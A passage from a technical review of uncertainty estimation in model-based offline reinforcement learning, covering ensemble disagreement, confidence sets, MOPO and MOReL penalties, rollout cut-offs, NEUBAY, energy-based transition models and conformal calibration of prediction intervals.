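$$\frac1N\sum_i\sigma_i^2 + \frac1N\sum_i(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. The left-hand sum is the predicted noise and the right-hand sum is the disagreement. Suppose five networks predict positions of 0.90, 0.95, 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.3. The combined standard deviation is 0.31, nearly all of it noise, and the standard deviation of the means alone is 0.07.

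Two early methods for learning from fixed datasets use other measures. In practice, *MOPO* (2020) takes the largest noise that any network predicts, which is 0.3 here, and *MOReL* (2020) takes the largest distance between two means, which is 0.2. MOPO's measure doesn't include disagreement between the networks. It probably works because the usual test environments are deterministic, so any noise that a network predicts there is an estimate of its own typical error. In a random environment, it would penalise noisy actions even after a million visits.

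### Why disagreement is not a confidence bound

If the networks in an ensemble closely fit the record of the machine that ran fast for 20 steps without a breakage, they all predict a breakage probability near zero. Some designers train each network on its own random resample of the data, but every resample also contains 20 steps without a breakage. The predictions are therefore almost identical, although a valid 95 per cent bound has a width of 0.28. Stopping the training early would leave some differences between the predictions, but their size would depend on the training time and not on the number of observations.

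Networks with the same architecture also tend to make the same mistakes. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a test system whose next state can jump from −1 to 1 when the current state crosses −0.5. Ordinary networks smoothed over the jump, predicting intermediate values that the system never produces there. An ensemble of such networks would probably agree on the wrong value.

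The networks in an ensemble tend to disagree more where data are missing. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble on rewards from one of two actions. The networks disagreed about ten times as much on the action missing from the data. So disagreement can be used to rank predictions by reliability, but its size has no fixed relation to the error or to a failure probability $\delta$.

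Some measures of uncertainty depend on how many networks the designer trains. If the predicted means were independent draws from a normal distribution, the largest difference between any two of them would average 2.3 standard deviations with 5 networks and 5.0 with 100, even though the data and the quality of the predictions would be the same.

### The confidence set for a general class of models

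Theory does offer a valid confidence set for neural networks, or for any other class of models. Suppose the true function $f^*$ is one of $M$ candidates, and each observation is $y_i = f^*(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$, with noise whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $L(f)$ be the total squared error of candidate $f$ on the data. Then

$$L(f) - L(f^*) = D - 2Z, \qquad D = \sum_i\big(f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)\big)^2, \qquad Z = \sum_i\varepsilon_i\big(f(x_i)-f^*(x_i)\big).$$

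A wrong candidate can fit better than the truth only if the noise happens to favour it, which makes $Z$ large. The quantity $\exp\big(Z/\sigma^2 - D/(2\sigma^2)\big)$ starts at 1 and never rises on average, like the gambler's wealth in the method of mixtures. The chance that it ever reaches $M/\delta$ is therefore at most $\delta/M$. By a union bound over the candidates, $Z$ stays below $D/2 + \sigma^2\ln(M/\delta)$ for all of them with probability at least $1-\delta$. Substituting this gives

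$$L(f^*) \le \min_f L(f) + \beta, \qquad \beta = 2\sigma^2\ln(M/\delta).$$

The confidence set consists of every candidate whose squared error is within $\beta$ of the best fit's. Its width at an input $x$ is the largest distance between the best fit's prediction and any other member's.

The allowance $\beta$ depends on the noise, the failure probability and the number of candidates, but not on the number of observations. With $\sigma = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and a million candidates, $\beta$ is 0.34. If a candidate differs from the true model by 0.1 at every input, each observation adds about 0.01 to its squared error, so about 34 observations rule it out.

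A network with four hidden layers of 200 units has more than 120,000 weights. With 32-bit weights, the logarithm of the number of possible networks is about 2.7 million, and $\beta$ is about 53,000. Ruling out the same error of 0.1 then takes 5.3 million observations. Theorists reduce this figure by counting only networks that give noticeably different predictions, but the usual counts still grow with the number of weights.

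The width is also hard to compute. For every state and action that the planner considers, the designer would have to search for the network that fits the data within $\beta$ and differs most from the best fit at that input. No known method does this reliably for deep networks, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee finding the best fit either. For a Gaussian process, the corresponding search has a closed-form answer, $\beta_t\sigma_t(x)$. Training an ensemble of five networks doesn't perform this search, because it produces five models that fit the data well without choosing any of them for being far from the others.

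### Recalibrating the predictions

If theory can't determine the scale, it might be possible to estimate it from data. In *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) set aside some of the transitions and compared the model's predicted probabilities with how often the outcomes occurred. For example, if only 70 per cent of outcomes fall below the model's predicted 90th percentile, the 90 per cent should be corrected to 70 per cent. They fitted a function that makes this correction at every probability level and applied it to all later predictions.

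The first experiment used LinUCB, an optimistic algorithm that assumes a linear relation between a description of the situation and each action's reward. The results are averages over 10 runs of 2,000 examples each. On artificial data that were linear, recalibration made no difference. On a census dataset, where the linear model was wrong, it raised the total reward from 208 to 604, out of a possible 1,200. It raised the reward from 558 to 678 on another dataset and from 131 to 199 on a third. The gain on a fourth, from 1,429 to 1,676, is less certain because each figure has a margin of about 160.

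The second experiment was about ordering perishable goods for a supermarket chain in Ecuador. A network learned to predict demand for the 100 best-selling items from sales between January 2014 and May 2016, and Malik and colleagues tested the resulting orders on the following three months. The loss was the number of units that spoiled plus the number that customers wanted but couldn't buy. Recalibration reduced it from 20,506 to 16,793, a fall of 18 per cent (their text gives 14). Spoilage rose from 3,148 to 7,466 units, but unmet demand fell from 17,358 to 9,327, so the original model had led the agent to order too little.

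In their third experiment, Malik and colleagues recalibrated an ensemble on three simulated control tasks. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the agent came close to the best known performance after about 180,000 steps. They report that the leading method needed twice as much data.

These gains come from better predictions of outcomes, but the predictions are still not a bound on the transition model. Calibration is an average over the states and actions in the data, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose half the machine's recorded steps are fast, with a breakage rate of 5 per cent, and half are slow, with no breakages. A model that predicts 2.5 per cent for every step is perfectly calibrated on these data. Under this model, fast running is worth 8.2 and slow running 6.5, but the true values are 6.9 and 8, so the agent picks the worse policy.

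With a fixed dataset, a new policy may also visit states that the held-out records hardly cover. In the control tasks, the agent kept collecting data and refitted the correction after every trial.

### Penalties, cut-offs and stopped rollouts

Most methods for fixed datasets accept an ensemble's uncertainty $u(s,a)$ without a valid scale and leave the designer to supply one. MOPO plans with the reward

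$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a).$$

Its guarantee, like the earlier one for counted states, requires a valid penalty. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes the practical algorithm, which trains an ensemble on the dataset, simulates short sequences of steps called rollouts, subtracts the penalty from each simulated reward and trains a policy on the result. The uncertainty estimate here is a heuristic, so $\lambda$ has to convert it into units of reward and compensate for any underestimate of the error.

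Suppose a little-used route has a predicted reward of 1.0 per step with an ensemble standard deviation of 0.20, and a familiar route has a predicted reward of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The agent switches to the familiar route once the penalty weight $\lambda$ exceeds 1.33. If the designer instead measures uncertainty by the largest difference between any two networks' mean predictions, the agent switches at about 0.57 with 5 networks and about 0.27 with 100. A value of $\lambda$ from one paper may therefore be of little use in another that has a different uncertainty measure or ensemble size.

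MOReL divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that in the practical version, a pair is unknown if the largest distance between any two networks' predictions exceeds a cut-off. An unknown pair leads to an absorbing state called HALT and a reward of $-\kappa$. Known pairs keep their full reward, as if the model were exact there. The designer has to choose both the cut-off and $\kappa$, which must be large enough that halting is never the better option.

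Other methods use uncertainty to decide where a simulated rollout stops.

| Setting | Too small | Too large |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty coefficient $\lambda$ | The policy seeks rewards that exist only in the model | The policy stays close to the recorded behaviour, even where the model is accurate |
| Cut-off for unknown pairs | Much of the useful data counts as unknown | Large errors go unpenalised |
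| Cut-off for stopping rollouts | Rollouts are short, and training relies on the value estimate at their end | Errors build up from step to step |

When a rollout stops, the agent still needs a value for the steps that would have followed. In MOReL this value is negative. Fang and colleagues set it to zero, which is pessimistic if rewards are positive. Ni and colleagues use the agent's estimate of the value, so stopping carries no penalty.

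Uncertainty penalties are still used, including on real robots. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to another training algorithm and uses it to train robot policies from recorded data.

### Comparing uncertainty with true error

Lu and colleagues tested whether the common uncertainty measures are large where the model is wrong. They used D4RL, a standard collection of fixed datasets from simulated robots, and measured the squared error of the predicted next state.

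In one test, they trained an ensemble on one dataset and evaluated it on data that other policies had collected from the same robot. In the other, they trained policies inside the model without any penalty and picked the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They then replayed these policies' model-generated steps in the real simulator. The second test is closer to the conditions a penalty must handle, because these policies had learned to exploit the model's errors. The table gives rank correlations between uncertainty and error, where 1 means that the predictions have the same order by uncertainty as by error.

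| Measure | HalfCheetah, other datasets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest difference between means (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Combined standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

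The combined standard deviation did best throughout, but only by a small margin. On HalfCheetah, every measure became less reliable once a policy had exploited the model. A high correlation also doesn't show that the uncertainties have the right scale, because dividing them all by 1,000 would leave the table unchanged but make the penalty useless at the same $\lambda$.

Lu and colleagues also tested how well the measures flag the worst 1 per cent of errors, which is how a cut-off uses them. A randomly chosen bad prediction had a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen ordinary one 93 per cent of the time. But the average precision, roughly the share of flagged predictions that are actually bad, was at most 0.27. Most flags were therefore false, and an agent that stops at each one discards many good predictions. The measures were worse at detecting distance from the data, and sometimes gave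 low uncertainty to points far from any recorded one. This can be harmless, since a network may still predict well there.

An optimisation program then selected the uncertainty measure, $\lambda$, the rollout length and the number of networks for each of 12 datasets. The average score rose from 34.2 for MOPO to 65.2, where 0 is a random policy and 100 an expert one. The best $\lambda$ ranged from 0.21 to 39.08 and the best rollout length from 5 to 47 steps, whereas MOPO had been tuned using only the values 1 and 5 for both. Part of the range in $\lambda$ comes from the measures' different units, but the best $\lambda$ still ranged from 0.99 to 37.28 among the datasets for which the program selected the combined standard deviation.

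### Planning without a penalty

Ni and colleagues (December 2025) question whether the penalty is needed. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, treats an ensemble of 100 networks as a sample of plausible environments. It draws one network for each rollout and trains a policy to do well on average across the ensemble. The policy takes the full history of the current episode as input, so it can infer during use which environment it is in.

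They illustrate the idea with two actions and 100 steps. The dataset covers only one action, which succeeds half the time. An agent with a large penalty always takes that action and earns a total reward of about 50. Suppose an agent without a penalty tries the other action ten times first. If that action succeeds 30 per cent of the time and the agent then switches back, its expected total falls by 2. If the action succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the agent keeps taking it, the expected total rises by 30.

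Without a penalty, something else has to prevent overestimated values. Suppose every step earns 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, so the true value is 100, but the agent's estimate is 150. A ten-step rollout replaces the first ten steps of this estimate with simulated rewards, which leaves about 45 of the 50 excess points. A 200-step rollout leaves about 7. Long rollouts therefore reduce the overestimate, provided that the model's predictions stay accurate.

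NEUBAY keeps rollouts accurate by normalising the signals inside each network, which limits how far a prediction can move in one step. It also stops a rollout when the networks' disagreement exceeds the largest value found in the dataset. Most rollouts could then run for dozens or hundreds of steps.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
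| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (a robotic hand) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (a robot in a maze) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and its lead was statistically significant on 3. For Adroit and AntMaze, the comparison is with the best other model-based method. NEUBAY did best on data from poor policies and on data that covered many different situations, and worst on narrow data from moderately good policies.

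Ni and colleagues also varied the penalty and the cut-off. In their version, $\lambda = 1$ subtracts 1 from the reward for a state-action pair with average uncertainty. The Adroit and AntMaze rows leave out datasets on which the method scored zero.

| Benchmark | No penalty, highest cut-off | $\lambda=0.2$ | $\lambda=5$ | No penalty, cut-off at 99th percentile | No penalty, cut-off at 90th percentile |
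|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 80.4 | 57.4 | 45.1 | 22.5 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 59.8 | 42.5 | 36.3 | 16.7 |
| Adroit | 42.2 | 34.2 | 34.1 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 3.2 | 12.0 | 38.4 | 32.7 |

The cut-off mattered more than the penalty everywhere except in AntMaze. A rollout through typical data lasts about 10 steps if one recorded pair in ten exceeds the cut-off, and about 100 if one in a hundred does. Short rollouts leave most of an overestimated value in place, and the scores collapsed as expected. In AntMaze the agent is rewarded only for reaching its goal, so even a small penalty at each step may outweigh the distant reward.

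Every setting in the table keeps a cut-off based on disagreement, so these results do not show that an agent can ignore its uncertainty. Reducing the ensemble from 100 networks to 5 lowered the D4RL average from 80.1 to 65.9. The penalty also helped on some datasets. On Hopper's "medium" dataset, which comes from a moderately good policy, it raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The comparison may understate the benefit of penalties, because Ni and colleagues kept the other settings that had worked best without one.

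NEUBAY's policy also learns during use, which many applications of fixed datasets do not allow. Trying an unknown action ten times does little harm in a simulated game but may be unacceptable in a hospital. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

### Energy-based transition models

In a February 2026 preprint, Fang and colleagues keep the penalty but change the model. Their network takes a state, an action and a possible next state, and outputs an energy, a number that is low for plausible transitions and high for implausible ones. To predict, the agent starts from a guess at the next state and adjusts it in small noisy steps towards lower energy. Because the network doesn't have to output a single average, it can represent a jump between two outcomes.

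The network learns by comparing recorded next states with false ones. Random false states are usually so implausible that the network learns little from them. Fang and colleagues instead create false states that resemble real ones by compressing real next states into a few numbers, perturbing these numbers and expanding the result.

The method stops a rollout as too uncertain if the energy of the predicted next state is above a threshold. Otherwise, it applies a penalty of $\lambda$ times the standard deviation of the next state's estimated value across five models. This penalty counts only disagreement that changes the value. An ordinary ensemble penalty counts any disagreement about the next state, so, like an L1 bound, it can overstate the harm from a wrong prediction.

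Their performance guarantee has one term for each use. The loss compared with the best policy is at most twice the expected total of the valid penalties along that policy's path, plus

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\Pr(\text{the best policy ever enters the high-energy region}),$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. For $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a 10 per cent chance of entering that region adds 20 to the possible loss, on a scale up to 100. A lower threshold makes this chance larger, while a higher one admits predictions for which the penalty may be invalid. The theorem assumes that some known multiple of the value spread bounds the error wherever the energy is low. It therefore assumes the scale that an ensemble fails to provide.

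The method averaged 80.8 on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets. Fang and colleagues call this state of the art, and the best competitor in their table scored 80.0, but Ni and colleagues list an earlier method, VIPO, at 83.6. Energy had a correlation of 0.79 with prediction error on HalfCheetah data that included artificially disturbed samples. This is probably an easier test than data from policies that have learned to exploit the model.

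Removing the penalty lowered the scores much more than removing the threshold did. The table compares this result with NEUBAY's on the same three "medium" datasets.

| Dataset | Fang and colleagues, full method | Without the threshold | Without the penalty | NEUBAY, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 107.0 | 93.5 | 69.3 | 54.2 |
| Walker2d | 92.7 | 89.5 | 66.0 | 106.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 76.9 | 73.6 | 54.9 | 78.6 |

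On Walker2d and HalfCheetah, NEUBAY without a penalty did better than the energy-based method with one, although the energy-based method lost more than 20 points without its penalty. On Hopper, neither method did well without a penalty. The energy-based method's rollouts last only 5 steps, so it has no long simulated rewards to correct an overestimated value. Whether an agent needs a penalty thus depends on what else limits its errors. The two systems differ in many other ways, however, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of rollout length.

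### Choosing the settings without the real environment

All these scores come from agents whose designers could test them in the real simulator. Ni and colleagues chose two settings per dataset by how well the final policy performed in that simulator, which they describe as common practice. Fang and colleagues' penalty coefficients range from 0.5 to 2.5 across datasets, and their energy thresholds range from −10 to 5. A hospital with only its records can't choose settings this way. Laroche and colleagues' tuned penalty for counted states had the same weakness.

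A rule can instead set the scale $\lambda$ from quantities available during training. Lu and colleagues adjusted $\lambda$ automatically to hold the penalty to a fixed target, using the same target and a rollout length of 20 steps for every dataset. The average score was 49.0, and the improvement over MOPO was about half of what tuning for each dataset achieved. The rule corrects for the units of the uncertainty, since halving every uncertainty would double $\lambda$, but it can't guarantee that the penalty is larger than the model's error.

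Setting the cut-off at a percentile of the uncertainty in the dataset also avoids the problem of units, but the right percentile depends on the method. Fang and colleagues recommend a default energy threshold at the 95th percentile of the training data. In NEUBAY, which has no penalty and doesn't treat stopping as a loss, cut-offs at the 90th and 99th percentiles both ruined performance on most benchmarks.

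A more ambitious approach is to test each candidate policy on the learned models. Ni and colleagues propose this for NEUBAY and cite Fellows and colleagues' (2025) work on fully offline reinforcement learning. The test could reveal a policy that does well under some networks and badly under others, but it can't detect an error that all the networks share. For example, fast running would pass the test after 20 fast steps without a breakage, whatever the value of $\lambda$.

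## Checking a bound and correcting its width

### What real data can test

Nobody ever observes a transition probability. When the machine runs fast for one step, it either breaks or keeps working, and neither outcome lies inside or outside an interval for the breakage rate. Real records can therefore test only predictions of the next state. To test a bound on the probabilities themselves, the designer needs a simulated environment with known probabilities:

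1. Choose true probabilities that resemble the application.
2. Let the agent collect many separate datasets, choosing its own actions as it would in use.
3. Compute the bounds for each dataset, and count the datasets in which any bound excludes the truth at any step.

The designer should repeat this test for several sets of true probabilities. Fiedler and colleagues tested a constant $\beta$ this way on 100 functions, and its failure rate varied greatly between functions.

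Checking prediction intervals against observed transitions can easily miss an error in the model, because the intervals also have to cover noise. Suppose the next position has a noise standard deviation of 0.3, and the predicted mean is off by 0.1 although the bound allows only 0.02. A 95 per cent interval based on the noise then misses 6.3 per cent of the time instead of 5. Over 200 transitions, that adds two or three misses, too few to notice. The average signed prediction error is a better check here. Its standard error over 200 transitions is 0.021, so an average error of 0.1 is nearly five standard errors from zero.

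### Counting misses

To test prediction intervals, the designer sets aside some transitions before training and counts the misses, which are the transitions that fall outside their intervals. With 200 independent transitions and accurate 95 per cent intervals, the expected number of misses is 10, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200\times0.05\times0.95}$, or about 3. The count is from 4 to 16 about 97 per cent of the time. More than 16 misses suggest that the intervals are too narrow, and fewer than 4 suggest that they are too wide.

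With 200 transitions, a miss count consistent with the claimed rate is weak evidence that the intervals are wide enough. Intervals that claim to miss 5 per cent of the time but miss 10 per cent would still pass, with 16 misses or fewer, in about one test in five. With 1,000 transitions, they would almost never pass a comparable test.

Confirming a low failure rate takes far more data. Supporting a failure rate of at most 0.001 takes about 3,000 tests without a miss, because a bound that failed at that rate would pass all of them with probability $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5 per cent. If one miss occurs, about 4,700 tests are needed in total.

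These figures assume that misses are independent, but consecutive transitions often share the same error. If the 200 transitions come in blocks of ten that either all miss or all hit, accurate intervals would give 20 or more misses in 26 per cent of tests. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) counted 10,000 recorded steps from a walking robot as only 20 independent trajectories of 400 steps each.

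The designer should also count misses separately for each action, and for common and rare states, because bounds that are too narrow in some places and too wide in others can still produce the expected total number of misses.

### New states and longer predictions

Intervals that fit the old data can fail on states that only the new policy visits. If a short trial is safe, the designer should run the new policy and count again how often outcomes fall outside the intervals. The designer should also test predictions as far ahead as the planner uses them, because the model's errors accumulate when it predicts from its own predictions.

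Singh, an independent researcher, ran this check on the released version of the robot model with an uncertainty penalty mentioned earlier. Its uncertainty estimate is the disagreement among its five networks. If errors were normally distributed and the disagreement had the right scale, intervals of one standard deviation either side of the prediction would contain 68 per cent of the true values. They contained 16 per cent at one step and 4.6 per cent over 100 steps. Disagreement still tended to be larger where errors were larger, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps.

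No single multiplier could correct the width for every number of steps, since reaching 68 per cent coverage took a factor of 6.6 at one step, 31 over 100 steps and 42 over 368. The factor grows partly because the released code averages the five networks' predictions and feeds the average back to every network, so their disagreements don't accumulate. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, coverage over 100 steps rose from 4.6 to 33 per cent.

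He also fitted a separate multiplier for each prediction length on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. This brought the coverage of the one-standard-deviation intervals to within ten percentage points of 68 per cent. Over 100 steps, the two-standard-deviation intervals still had only 84 per cent coverage instead of 95, because very large errors, which a safety limit depends on, were more common than under a normal distribution.

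The released model may have trained on the same ten episodes, since there is no record of which data it used. For models that Singh trained himself and tested on unseen episodes, the multipliers passed only 72 of 180 separate checks, although average coverage over 100 steps was 67 per cent. He trained no policies, so the study doesn't show how much the wrong scale would reduce reward.

### Conformal calibration

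Conformal calibration sets the width of a prediction interval directly from past errors. The designer runs the finished model on $n$ held-out transitions, sorts the errors by size, and uses the $k$th smallest as the width, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and $\alpha$ is the permitted miss rate. With 200 transitions and $\alpha = 0.05$, the width is the 191st smallest error.

The guarantee requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The next error is then equally likely to have any rank among all 201 errors. It falls within the width if its rank is 191 or lower, which has a probability of $191/201$, or just over 95 per cent. The argument requires no assumptions about the model or the shape of the noise, so it applies to neural networks too, although an inaccurate model will have a large width.

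The 95 per cent is an average over calibration datasets as well as over new transitions. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) points out that the coverage of a radius calibrated once and then kept depends on the calibration dataset. With 200 transitions, this coverage has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points and is below about 92 per cent in one dataset in twenty. A designer who wants more protection can use the 196th smallest error, which gives a width that covers at least 95 per cent of new transitions in 97 per cent of calibration datasets.

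Planning several steps ahead requires an interval for the whole path. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes two ways to calculate one. To keep the overall miss rate to 10 per cent over 50 steps, a union bound needs a miss rate of 0.2 per cent at each step, which takes at least 499 calibration trajectories. A tighter method calculates one score per trajectory, such as its largest error, and calibrates that score. Nine trajectories are then enough for a finite width, though a width based on so few would be unreliable.

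A conformal interval can't replace a confidence set for the transition probabilities. If fast running breaks the machine 5 per cent of the time, a prediction set containing only "working" has the required 95 per cent coverage but leaves out breakdown, the only outcome that makes fast running worse than slow running. A conformal interval's width also includes noise, so it doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulate, which makes it unsuitable for an optimistic agent.

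### When the policy changes the data

A new policy visits different states, so the model's errors under it are no longer exchangeable with those under the old policy. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured the effect on a model that predicts what a robot arm's camera will see next. They kept the model fixed and shifted the test data towards larger arm movements, where its errors were larger. The coverage of ordinary 90 per cent sets fell to 81.6, 69.0 and 55.0 per cent as the shift grew.

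Their correction weights each calibration error by how many times as often its state and action occur under the new policy, so an error counts three times if its state and action have become three times as common. With estimated weights, coverage returned to 90.9 per cent under the strongest shift, but the weighting reduced 500 calibration errors to the equivalent of 73 equally weighted ones. Capping the weights at 5 made better use of the data but lowered coverage to 83.8 per cent.

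This test was favourable to the correction because Mittal and Gupta drew the calibration and test samples from the same 192 transitions, and the form of their weight estimate matched the shift they had created. The guarantee covers only one-step predictions, and weighting cannot help with states or actions that are missing from the old data.

The width can also change the policy. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) simulated a car that keeps a calibrated distance from a pedestrian's predicted path. When this distance is large, the car hardly affects the pedestrian, so the prediction errors are small. If the designer then reduces the distance to match those errors, the car drives closer, the pedestrian moves aside, and the errors grow. When they recalibrated after each policy change, using 1,000 runs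 each time, coverage was near zero in the early rounds, although the target was 90 per cent.

Their remedy is to add a margin for the next policy change. Let $r$ be the current radius, $q$ the newly calibrated one, and $\kappa$ a limit on how much the errors can grow per unit of change in the radius. When $q$ is below $r$, the new radius $r'$ has to satisfy

$$r' \ge q + \kappa(r-r'), \qquad\text{so the smallest choice is}\qquad r' = \frac{q+\kappa r}{1+\kappa}.$$

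In a second test, with small simulated helicopters, the first radius was 8 metres, the radius estimated from the errors was 1.31 metres, and $\kappa$ was 0.6. The rule gave 3.82 metres, and after a few more rounds the radius settled at about 1 metre. In the car test, this rule kept coverage at the target. In the helicopter test, simpler rules caused no collisions either, because the other helicopters had also learned to avoid them.

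The designer has to know $\kappa$, which raises the same difficulty as the Lipschitz constants for a Gaussian process. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) also adds an offset to carry a threshold from one policy to the next, and this offset requires a limit on how much a policy change can affect the errors.

Other methods give weaker guarantees. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one form of repeated calibration guarantees that the process converges under certain conditions, but not that each new policy has the right coverage. Online adjustment guarantees only the long-run average. *CAS* (2026), a paper on search agents, restates a rule of this kind by Gibbs and Candès:

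$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With a target $\alpha$ of 0.05 and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.01, each miss lowers the permitted miss rate by 0.0095 and so widens the next interval, while each hit raises it by 0.0005. The rule works however the data change, but it learns that an interval is too narrow only by missing.

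### Choosing the width by its cost

The usual 95 per cent confidence level has no special connection to the cost of a decision. Suppose a shop must order a perishable item whose demand is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 units. Each unsold unit costs 1, and each unit of unmet demand costs 3. The shop plans for the worst demand within $w$ units of the mean, so it orders $w/2$ units more than the mean.

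| Width $w$ | Coverage | Order above the mean | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 16.0 |
| 6.7 | 50% | 3.4 | 13.5 |
| 13.5 | 82% | 6.7 | 12.7 |
| 19.6 | 95% | 9.8 | 13.3 |
| 32.9 | 99.9% | 16.5 | 17.3 |

Cost is lowest at 82 per cent coverage. At 99.9 per cent, the shop would do better to ignore the uncertainty. If unmet demand cost 9 per unit, the best coverage would be 89 per cent.

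Zhou and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, estimate this trade-off from data. Ordinary conformal risk control starts from a permitted risk and finds a set size that achieves it. Their inverse method starts from a range of set sizes and estimates the risk of each. For every size, it computes the worst-case decision, then measures on $n$ calibration cases how often the outcome fell outside the set and how much the decision cost compared with the best one in hindsight. To allow for the next, unseen case, it adds one case with the largest possible loss $B$:

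$$\text{estimated risk} = \frac{n\times\text{average loss} + B}{n+1}.$$

Four misses in 100 cases give an estimated miss rate of $5/101$, or 4.95 per cent. On average over datasets, this estimate is at least as large as the true miss rate. For a 95 per cent guarantee from a single dataset of 1,000 cases, the designer would have to add 4.6 percentage points to the estimated miss rate.

If the designer picks a width after looking at the risk estimates, the estimate for that width is likely to be too favourable, just as the policy that looks best among several tends to perform worse than estimated. Zhou and Zhu therefore split the calibration data in half. The designer chooses the width on one half and re-estimates its risk on the other.

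The inverse method was tested on simulated ordering, investment, route-finding and linear optimisation problems. Three standard methods produced 95 per cent sets that rarely missed but led to costly decisions. The inverse method chose set sizes close to the best one for a given preference between misses and cost.

All four are one-shot problems in which the outcome reveals what the best decision would have been. For example, a shop that can count its unmet demand can work out afterwards what it should have ordered. But a hospital's records don't show how a patient would have responded to another treatment, so a designer planning from fixed data usually can't calculate the loss directly. Choosing among standard confidence regions doesn't remove the problem. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that even optimised Bayesian credible regions can give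 worse policies than necessary.

### Covering every plausible model

Sometimes several models fit even unlimited data equally well, for example because the records omit something that affects the outcome. A confidence region can then have a 95 per cent probability of covering each of these models individually, or of covering all of them at once. *Set Coverage and Robust Policy* (Henry and Onatski, 2012) shows why a worst-case planner needs the second guarantee.

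In the paper's example, half a population is male and half is talented. Two models fit the data, one in which all the talented people are men and one in which they are all women. A planner can offer a course to men, to women or to everyone. Each talented person who takes it adds $B$. Each untalented person who takes it, and each talented person who misses out, subtracts $B$.

| Offer the course to | If all talent is male | If all talent is female |
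|---|---|---|
| Men | $B/2$ | $-B$ |
| Women | $-B$ | $B/2$ |
| Everyone | 0 | 0 |

If the region contains both models, the planner offers the course to everyone and can't lose. If it leaves out the model in which all talent is female, the planner offers the course only to men and predicts a gain of $B/2$ per person, but the result may be a loss of $B$. A region that covers each model 95 per cent of the time may leave out one or the other in up to 10 per cent of datasets, and each omission leads the planner to choose a policy that risks a similar loss.

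Separate bounds on a transition model's state-action pairs have a similar weakness, since a planner that uses all of them needs them all to hold at once. The simulated test above therefore counts a dataset as a failure if any bound fails. Counting the share of bounds that fail would make the protection look better than it is. Petrik and Russel showed that a pessimistic planner can use a set with less than full coverage if the set gives a valid lower limit on the return of the policy the planner chooses, but the designer then has to check that limit.

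### Symptoms and corrections

Comparing a model-based agent with one that uses no model can help show whether a bound is too wide or too narrow. In *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Talvitie, Shao and colleagues (2024) used Q-learning, a standard method that learns the values of actions directly from experience, for this comparison. They tested the agents in a corridor with a prize at the far end and several indicator lights. The model-based agent gave less weight to the model's predictions when its uncertainty measure was high.

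One measure added up the uncertainty in every part of the state, including a light that rarely mattered. Even with the best tuning, the agent did no better than Q-learning because it hardly used its model. Another measure was the variation in predicted values across 10 or 40 simulated futures. In a version with ten prize lights, the model gave the prize a chance of only 1 in 59,049, so the simulations almost never included it and the measure was close to zero. The agent relied on the wrong predictions and did worse than Q-learning. Talvitie and colleagues' method tracks the smallest and largest possible value of each variable, so an unlikely outcome still counts, and with it the agent used the model successfully.

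If an agent performs only as well as Q-learning, this suggests that its uncertainty estimate is too high, while worse performance suggests that the estimate is too low. Other faults can cause the same results, so the designer should also check the estimate directly.

| Use and fault | Symptom | Check | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, too narrow | A few runs settle early on a poor action and never recover | In a simulator, count the runs that abandon the best action | Widen the bound; allow for larger noise, dependence or change |
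| Exploration, too wide | The agent keeps trying actions that have done badly many times | See whether the set still allows every model, as with an L1 radius above 2 | Use a tighter inequality before shrinking the width |
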